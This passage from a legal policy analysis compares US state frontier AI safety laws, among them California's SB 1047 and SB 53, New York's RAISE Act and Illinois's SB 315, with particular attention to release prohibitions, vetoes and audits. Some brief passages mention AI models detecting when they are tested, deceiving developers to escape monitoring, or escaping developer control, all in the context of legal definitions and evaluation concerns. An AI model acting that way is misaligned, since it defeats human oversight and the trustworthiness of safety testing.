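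Publishing the weights would be much harder to defend. The company's tests had to allow for changes people might make after release, and Brookings noted that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The August amendments introduced a $10 million floor so that people who made cheap modifications would not have a developer's duties. But the floor also appeared in the definition of a "covered model derivative", so a copy that someone fine-tuned for $2.50 seems to fall outside that term. The attorney general could answer that the original model had materially enabled the harm, and that the company should have expected the modification. This is probably the better reading, but the company would have an argument against it.

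### What the companies, researchers and sponsors said

On 21 August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the company's own version and the original, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It liked that developers would have to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them but could choose the details themselves. Its remaining concerns included the audit rules, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions.

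A year later, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. That description fits the July text of SB 1047, which Anthropic criticized in its first letter, better than it fits the enrolled bill, whose flexibility Anthropic had praised.

On 21 August 2024, the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and because state officials would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision.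 He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols mostly on the grounds that they were state agencies, and it never discussed the release prohibition.

OpenAI's position would have been stronger if a federal law had been close to passing. The enrolled bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so signing it would not have stopped Congress from setting a national rule. Anthropic agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Two years later, Congress still had not enacted a deployment condition.

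Some members of Congress also opposed the bill. On 7 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent Wiener a letter with Representative Zoe Lofgren's objections. In a passage that OpenAI quoted, she warned that companies might simply not release models in California. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged that the August amendments added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems with the bill's "underlying construct".

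Meta's complaint bore more directly on the release condition. Rob Sherman, a vice president at the company, told Wiener that he shared the aim of developing capable models safely but that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also repeated Meta's point that it could not meet standards that did not exist. That was a reasonable objection to a bill that demanded assurance about a model's capabilities, but it is weaker against a reasonable care standard, which requires what a sensible company would do with the methods it has. Google also sent Wiener a letter raising concerns, according to ThePrint.

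The open-source developers Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals in a joint letter of 8 August but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the serious harm it might do to open source. The AI Alliance, an industry group, predicted that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and increase their dependence on proprietary ones. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Wiener had told startup founders he supported open source. By August he had addressed the narrower complaints, and the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. The broader conflict over publishing the weights of dangerous models was still unresolved.

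Academic critics made similar points. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI and that new programmers would have to predict every use of their models. A group of Caltech researchers wrote in a letter that it was "virtually impossible" to show that a model could never cause catastrophic harm. Brookings, which recounts both objections, pointed out that when the letter appeared, the bill required only reasonable assurance.

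Supporters thought the requirements were modest. Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody had to prove anything or prevent every harm, and that the duties did not apply to anyone spending less than $100 million on compute. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

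### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with more of Wiener's case than many opponents had. He said California could not wait for a catastrophe, developers should adopt safety protocols, and bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also said the state had a role in regulating national security risks from AI and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, so OpenAI's central argument was not his reason for the veto.

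Newsom's main objection was to the size threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. This objection was to the bill's scope and would have applied equally if the bill had required only a published report.

The reply to Newsom is that a size threshold is a workable way to decide who has to test. SB 1047 used both size and an evaluation of actual risks, which Newsom had contrasted. Size determined which developers had duties, and each of those developers then had to assess what its own model could do. A law that ignored size would need another way to choose which of the thousands of available models to test, or would have to require testing for all of them. The Assembly privacy committee had accepted that smaller models might become dangerous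 or larger ones prove harmless, and had made the compute figure adjustable for that reason.

Newsom's objection is right in one respect. No regulator could lower the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold, so a biology model that cost $5 million to train would have been exempt however dangerous it was. That is a reason to add a second criterion for specialised models, but it does not show that the public would be safer with no duties on developers of the largest models.

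He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection, too, was mostly about scope. It fits catastrophic misuse less well than it fits hiring software or medical devices, where the harm depends on where the product is installed. A person planning a biological attack can use the same chatbot that others use to write emails. The bill's duties also applied to each model as a whole, so a developer did not have to repeat them for each basic function.

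Newsom also objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. Of his objections, this was the most relevant to the release condition, because developers often lacked the evidence needed to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. But he did not say that developers could not make that judgement, or that the standard was too strict. A later California State Assembly analysis described the opposite risk, that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities.

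Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology is harder to reconcile with the enrolled text, which had developers write their own protocols and review them every year, and required the state to update the compute thresholds annually from 2027. The cost floor and the list of critical harms were rigid, but the requirements a developer had to meet before release were less so. Newsom also warned that the bill might curtail innovation, but he did not say which provision would do so.

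The veto message described the bill as requiring safeguards and policies and creating a new board, but never mentioned the prohibition on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The prohibition may have influenced the governor privately, since companies had lobbied against the bill for months, but the veto is poor evidence that he objected to a release condition as such.

Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can miss dangerous small models and overburden harmless large ones. But they call for different amendments, and Newsom proposed neither. He promised to keep working with the legislature, and the state planned to convene a group of experts on "workable guardrails," including Li,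 who had opposed the bill.

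## New York's RAISE Act: a prohibition passed, signed and removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's release prohibition. The act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, also contained a release prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace almost all of it, and the replacement contains no such prohibition.

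### What the passed text required

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The definition had no revenue threshold, so the act would have covered a venture-funded start-up with no sales. It did not cover universities engaged in academic research.

Under the passed text, which AGORA reproduces, a large developer had to have a written safety and security protocol in place before it deployed a model. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its security against theft and misuse, and its tests, including tests covering what could happen if people modified the model or if it escaped the developer's control. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security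 division, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".

A separate clause prohibited the company from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company that deployed a dangerous model with poor safeguards would have broken both clauses. The prohibition mattered most for models that no available safeguard could make reasonably safe.

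Critical harm meant harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage to money or property, and that the developer's use, storage or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. It had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Harm inflicted by a human user counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the user's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

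### What "unreasonable" would have meant in court

The act did not define "unreasonable" or, unlike SB 1047, list factors for a court to consider. A judge would probably have turned to negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, under which a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L).

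Suppose that releasing a model without a certain safeguard adds a one in a thousand chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so a company that skipped a $200,000 safeguard would look unreasonable. But the same risk would not justify keeping the model off the market for a year if that cost $2 billion in sales. Courts seldom apply the calculation this literally, particularly when the loss is a hundred deaths. For a new kind of model, nobody may know the probability of harm even roughly, and experts would probably have spent much of a trial arguing about it.

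The act let the attorney general bring a civil action and did not shift the burden of proof to the developer. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that its claim is more likely true than not. The attorney general would therefore have had to show that the risk was probably unreasonable, not that a catastrophe was probable. A one percent chance of a hundred deaths might well have been enough, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

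The attorney general might have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get a company's test results as evidence. The act let the attorney general demand a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol but gave no similar right to the results, which the company only had to record and keep.

The prohibition depended on whether the risk of releasing a model was reasonable, not on whether the model passed a test. A company could have released a model that had done badly in its own evaluations if safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. It could also have broken the law by releasing a model that had passed every evaluation, if those evaluations had ignored an obvious danger. The act did in effect require some testing, because the company had to implement a protocol that described its tests, but good results would only have been evidence in the company's favour.

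The prohibition also did not mention what the company knew or how careful it had been, so a careful company might have broken it by missing a danger, the same problem as in SB 1047's final clause. Because "deploy" included using a model as well as supplying it, a danger discovered after launch could arguably have made it unlawful to keep the model running.

### How the bill narrowed before it passed

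Bores introduced the bill in March 2025. Open States, which tracks state legislation, dates the Senate's two amended prints to 3 June and 9 June, and both houses passed the second on 12 June. The release prohibition has the same wording in both prints, but the legislature changed the definition of critical harm in the second, which narrowed what the clause prohibited. It also removed several duties. The table compares the passed text with the New York State Senate's copy of the 3 June print.

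| Provision | Print of 3 June | Print of 9 June, which became the signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by the model itself | Counted if the model acted with "limited human intervention" | Counted only if it acted with "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm by a human user | Counted if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counted only if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
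| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Staff who report dangers | Employers may not retaliate | No special protection |
| Companies training their first large model | Must write a protocol before training | No duty before training |

The legislature dropped the audit requirement before it voted on the bill, so Hochul's negotiators did not remove it. But Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit and the employee protections among the provisions that the final amendments removed from the act Hochul had signed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual audit as part of the law. Both seem to have relied on an earlier print of the bill.

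The loss of the audit significantly weakened the prohibition. The auditor would have checked compliance with the whole section, including the clause on unreasonable risk, and would have had to report any breaches. The developer would have had to publish that report, with redactions where the bill allowed them. Without the audit, the attorney general was the only outsider with a formal role in enforcing the clause.

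### Objections to the standard

R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), a May letter from several associations, criticised the bill's "rigid pre-deployment framework" and objected that developers would be responsible for harm from tools that other companies had built on their models. The stricter rule on human users in the 9 June print addressed much of the second objection.

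In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), NetChoice argued that the bill would burden developers with "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors", but the passed text excluded such harm by requiring the user's conduct to be foreseeable. NetChoice had a stronger objection that "unreasonable risk" was ambiguous. Carmakers are held to a similar standard, but they have decades of court decisions interpreting it, and an AI company would have had none.

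Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A judge would formally have made that decision, but few companies would have wanted to be the first defendant, so the attorney general's opinion might have prevailed without a trial.

IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance told legislative leaders the bill lacked clear standards for satisfactory procedures. The Alliance expected companies to withhold advanced models from New York. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that its drafters were "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs. He was right about the paperwork, because leading companies already produced most of it. The cost of the prohibition is harder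 to estimate, because it would have been close to nothing for a company with a harmless model and very large for one with a dangerous model.

### Hochul's rewrite

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, and Dayen, in The American Prospect, reported that she returned a marked-up draft that week, striking out the entire text and substituting California's SB 53 almost word for word. The draft had no release prohibition. It replaced the compute-spending test with a test of annual revenue above $500 million, and dropped the clause on distilled models, which the sponsors had included to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. The same companies already had to obey SB 53 in California,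 so New York would mainly have gained the power to punish them too.

Opponents had spent heavily. Lapowsky reported that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. In the week of the rewrite, a political committee funded by the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway and the industry group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

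None of this shows that donations led to the rewrite. Bores had also held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul, and Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said the draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. But the industry did get the main thing it had publicly requested, a law close to SB 53.

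Legislators would not accept a straight copy of California's text, and City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if Hochul insisted on one. By 19 December the two sides had agreed on a deal based on that text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the legislature won a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety plans and a new oversight office, but failed to restore the compute-spending test or the release prohibition. The article says the prohibition was replaced by a duty to provide a warning in the safety plan, but the final text contains no such duty. The closest requirement is that a company publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

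### The reasons for removing it

Hochul wrote in her approval memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She called the agreed changes "clarifications". The passage that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes lists requirements that the agreement would add but does not mention that the agreement would remove the prohibition. Newsom's veto message did not mention SB 1047's prohibition either.

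The main reason she gave publicly was to align with California. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes her as saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC also welcomed clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states.

This is a good reason to make definitions and forms match, but a weaker reason to remove the prohibition, because a company could have obeyed both the prohibition and SB 53 using mostly the same tests and documents. The industry could reply that companies tend to release one model for the whole country, so a New York judge's view of unreasonable risk would in effect have become a national rule. That is probably true, but it is an argument against letting one state set the limit, and it would apply even if New York's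 limit were sensible.

The complaint about specificity fits the prohibition better. But the same deal created an office with the power to make rules, and that office could have been assigned to define "unreasonable."

The sponsors presented the deal as a victory. Bores told City & State that it had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step", and Gounardes called the law the strongest in the country. Their joint statement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists where the law goes further than California's but does not mention that the prohibition was removed. The sponsors may well have been right to accept the deal if the alternative was a veto. Dayen had called Hochul's first draft a "gutting" of the act, and the later concessions did not restore the release condition.

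### Eight days in force

The prohibition appears to have been in force from 19 to 26 March 2026. The signed act was to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird also gave 19 March as the effective date.

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the chapter amendment was introduced on 6 January and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. By then the original act had been in effect for just over a week.

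The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changed the dates in two steps. Section 3 moved the original act's effective date to 1 January 2027, with immediate effect. Section 2 repeals the original article and inserts the new one on the date the original act takes effect, which is now also 1 January 2027. Neither version therefore applies from 27 March until 1 January 2027. Even if legislators cannot postpone a law that has already started, they can suspend it, and section 3 is most naturally read as a suspension. The bill does not backdate the postponement to 19 March.

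Many accounts miss the gap because they treat the original act and its amendments as one law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) records that the act entered into force on 19 March with a grace period, but it describes the amended duties, which Hochul had not yet signed by that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's note on the original signing gave 1 January 2027 as the apparent start date, which was correct only if the legislature passed the agreed amendments in time.

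The gap probably had no practical effect. Companies knew the legislature had agreed to remove the prohibition, and no lawsuit over that week is known. It is unclear whether the attorney general could still bring one.

### What survived and what the new office can do

The final act requires a large frontier developer, now defined by revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. If a company promises to withhold models above a certain level of danger, the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks that promise. But the company can rewrite the framework and has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently relax its limit and release the model before explaining the change.

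The legislature's statement of intent retains a trace of the old prohibition. In it, the legislature hopes for developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", but the statement creates no duty to do so.

The final act is stricter than California's in several ways:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must also report when it reasonably believes that one has occurred.
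- Its framework must describe in detail how it "handles" risks, while California asks how it "approaches" them.
- A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts, and help pay for the regulator.
- The maximum fine is higher for repeat violations.

New York's act is weaker than California's law in one respect. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that New York's act has no equivalent.

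The new office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It will receive incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It will publish an annual report from 2028. It can also make rules, a general power that California's law does not give its agency, and the act specifically allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements.

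The office might therefore learn that a company has a dangerous model before the public can use it. It could pass the information to the attorney general, but the act gives neither of them the power to block the release. The office also could not easily restore the prohibition by rule, because its rules must implement the act, which no longer limits how risky a released model may be. A large developer may not deploy a model without a current disclosure statement, but that statement contains nothing about safety.

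### The example developer under both texts

The passed text would have covered the example developer, whose $400 million training run was well above the spending threshold. The developer's inconclusive cyber tests would have mattered less than they did under SB 1047. Harm from a model coaching human hackers step by step would probably have fallen outside the definition, because the hackers' involvement was meaningful human intervention. But if the model might attack a power grid unaided after a single instruction, the developer would have had to consider whether that could cause $1 billion of damage or a hundred deaths or serious injuries.

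The company could have restricted the model's access to hacking tools, concluded that the remaining risk was reasonable and launched without anyone's approval. The attorney general could have sued the next day, but would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The company would have had to make the same judgment about risk even if it had kept the model in-house to write its own software.

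Under the final text, the developer's $20 billion of revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It must file its disclosure statement, pay its share of the office's costs, publish its framework and summarise the inconclusive tests in a report by the day of release. It can then launch even if it privately believes the risk is unreasonable, unless its own framework commits it to waiting, but it must not mislead the public about that risk.

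The passed text would have imposed every duty, including the prohibition, on a start-up with the same model and no revenue. The final text requires the start-up to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, but not to publish a risk assessment. The clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties names only large frontier developers.

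## Laws without a release prohibition: California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315

On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed another frontier AI bill by Senator Wiener. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and the results of their risk assessments. It does not limit how dangerous a released model may be. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law but does not decide whether the company may release a model.

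### The working group's case for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to help California design guardrails for AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) states that it does not argue for or against any particular legislation.

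The group's main concern was the shortage of evidence. It called current methods of evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc" and noted that models could often detect when they were being tested, so test results might understate the danger. Governments might impose useless rules if they acted on weak evidence, or act too late if they waited for more. The group therefore favoured a "trust but verify" approach, with policies that would produce more evidence, such as published risk assessments, outside testing, incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns.

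The group also thought disclosure would add little burden, because companies already produced much of the information for their own use. But they shared little of it. A 2024 index gave major developers an average score of 31 percent for transparency about risk mitigations. As a warning, the group described how ExxonMobil's researchers had modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

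This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not show that a release condition would be a mistake. Weak tests are a serious problem for a law that makes release depend on passing one, but a smaller one for a prohibition like SB 1047's, which barred release if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Any careful company has to consider that risk before a launch anyway. The group never compared the two approaches. Its own examples of successful regulation were pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, all of which regulate the product and not just what the seller discloses. It acknowledged that these products are easier to regulate within a state's borders than software is.

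By June 2025 there was more evidence of danger than when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues quoted OpenAI as saying that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. They also warned that transparency is often insufficient without outside verification.

### From the report to the bill

SB 53 adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action.

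The July draft was more demanding than the final act in some ways. If releasing a model "would pose a catastrophic risk", the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. That clause makes sense only if such a release is lawful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed requiring companies to give reasons for every release and to say in advance what they would do if a model reached each of their danger thresholds. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked every year whether companies were following their safety protocols and whether the protocols were clear enough to determine this.

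New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the vote. The California committee thought the requirement had just passed and cited it as one reason to support audits in SB 53. California's final act contains neither the audits nor the duty to explain a release.

Giving up the release prohibition did not win over SB 53's main opponents. The committee recorded opposition from Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill unless amended. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 but the final text only 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

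SB 53's $500 million revenue test also departed from the working group's advice on whom to cover. The group had warned against relying on general company characteristics because small companies can build powerful models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. The test spares start-ups the paperwork but, as in New York's final act, this includes any start-up with a dangerous model.

### What SB 53 requires

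A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. In AGORA's text of the act, the framework must cover how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from using its models internally. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

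The second main document is a transparency report, due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions where it can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

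Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the state could learn late about a theft that makes a catastrophe more likely.

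The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

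### Why a company can release a model it has reported as dangerous

The act sets no standard for the results in a transparency report, so a company could report that its model gives expert-level help with building a biological weapon and release the model at the same time, as long as the company's own framework allowed it.

The penalty clause confirms this reading because it does not cover the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The "due care" wording that New York later adopted appears only in the act's opening findings and creates no duty here either.

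The company might still face a negligence suit if somebody used the model to cause harm, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. A published admission that the company knew about the danger would help the victims' lawyers. The risk of a suit gives the company a reason to hold the model back, but the suit would come after the harm.

### How far a company's own promises bind it

A company's framework can still work much like a release condition, because SB 53, like New York's later act, makes it unlawful for the company to break a promise in its framework to withhold a dangerous model. That rule also solves a problem Bommasani and colleagues identified in whistleblower law. Many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have broken any law. Under SB 53, a safety employee who reports that a launch broke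 the framework is reporting a legal violation.

But the company decides what to promise. The act requires it to describe how it "approaches" its deployment reviews, and a framework saying that senior executives weigh the evidence case by case might satisfy this requirement. The company also has a reason to keep its promises vague, since the state can punish it for breaking precise ones. The Assembly committee's audit would have helped prevent this, because the auditor would have asked whether the protocol was clear enough to check.

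As in New York, a company could apparently drop a promise just before a launch and explain the change up to 30 days later.

The ban on false statements prevents a company from telling customers that a model is safe if its own tests show that the model is dangerous. The company also has to summarise the bad results by release day. Some companies would probably delay a launch to avoid publishing such a report, though others might decide that few customers would read it. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a company that relied on respectable tests that turned out to be wrong.

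SB 53 therefore restricts a company with a precise, cautious framework much more than one with a vague framework, even if their models are equally dangerous. The careful company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Public criticism may discourage this, since the company has to publish the new framework, but the act does not prevent it.

### Illinois adds an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's law and New York's amended one. Like New York, Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency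 Standards* (2026).

The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is an audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations.

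The audit wording that DLA Piper quotes is about the developer's compliance, so an auditor could give a good report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework and released a dangerous model. The title of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests instead that auditors will judge the models themselves.

The audit still addresses a weakness in SB 53, because outsiders can read a company's framework but usually cannot tell whether staff followed it before a launch. An auditor with access to internal records could find out, but may not be independent, since the developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor. Bommasani and colleagues had distinguished contractors hired by developers from true third parties, whom they valued for having no commercial ties to the company.

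An audit that finds breaches does not appear to automatically stop the developer from releasing a model or continuing to sell it. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a technology vendor's summary, says the developer must publish an audit summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The attorney general could then sue over those breaches. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

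The audit is also a poor check before release because it happens once a year, not once per model. A company could launch a model in February and get the audit in December, when it might already have replaced the model with a newer one.

The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, though less than California's committee thought they needed when it proposed 2030. The committee noted that AB 1405, one of several California measures on AI auditing, had prompted the same concern about a shortage of qualified auditors.

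Other Illinois bills also relied on published plans and outside checks. HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined a public safety plan with incident reports and audits, and extended some of these duties to large chatbot providers. The text of SB 3444 would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security rules or by making a specified kind of agreement with a federal agency.

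### The example developer under SB 53 and SB 315

The example developer, with its inconclusive cyber tests, is a large frontier developer under both laws.

SB 53's July draft would have covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final act's definition is narrower, and a company may not have to assess the risk of its model coaching human hackers. It must still assess the risk of the model attacking a power grid on its own if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The company must also summarise the result of that assessment, even if it is unclear.

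A company with inconclusive test results may or may not be able to release its model, depending on the wording of its own framework. If the framework commits the company to releasing a model only when it can rule out a dangerous cyber capability, the company would have to wait, much as it would under a developer determination. If the framework instead commits the company to withholding any model found to have such a capability, the company can release this one, because its tests have not found the capability. The company could also change the first wording to the second before the launch.

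On launch day, the company must not claim that its tests showed the model to be safe. If it has already been using the model internally, it must normally send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

In Illinois, an auditor would examine a 2028 launch as part of the annual audit. If the company had skipped a safety review promised in its framework, the auditor should report this, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the company had followed a permissive framework exactly, the auditor could find it fully compliant, even if nobody had established whether the model could attack a power grid.

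## Federal licensing and evaluation bills, 2023 to 2025

California, New York and Illinois leave the decision to release a model with the company that built it. Some US senators and an advocacy group wanted a federal agency to have a role in that decision. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for AI developers in September 2023, but their bill of September 2025 only required developers to take part in a government testing programme. Congress enacted neither proposal, nor any of those made in between.

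The table compares the proposals. The last column matters because a new agency could easily be slow or short of staff.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What the decision would turn on | If the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | A new independent oversight body | Whether the company runs four kinds of safety programme | Probably no release, though the framework is unclear |
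| Center for AI Policy model bill, April 2024 | A new agency, through panels of three | A score on a list of safety factors | No release |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | An agency for Congress to choose | Whether the model has sufficient safeguards against four risks | No release |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | An under secretary of commerce | Whether safeguards against national security risks fall short | The developer may release |
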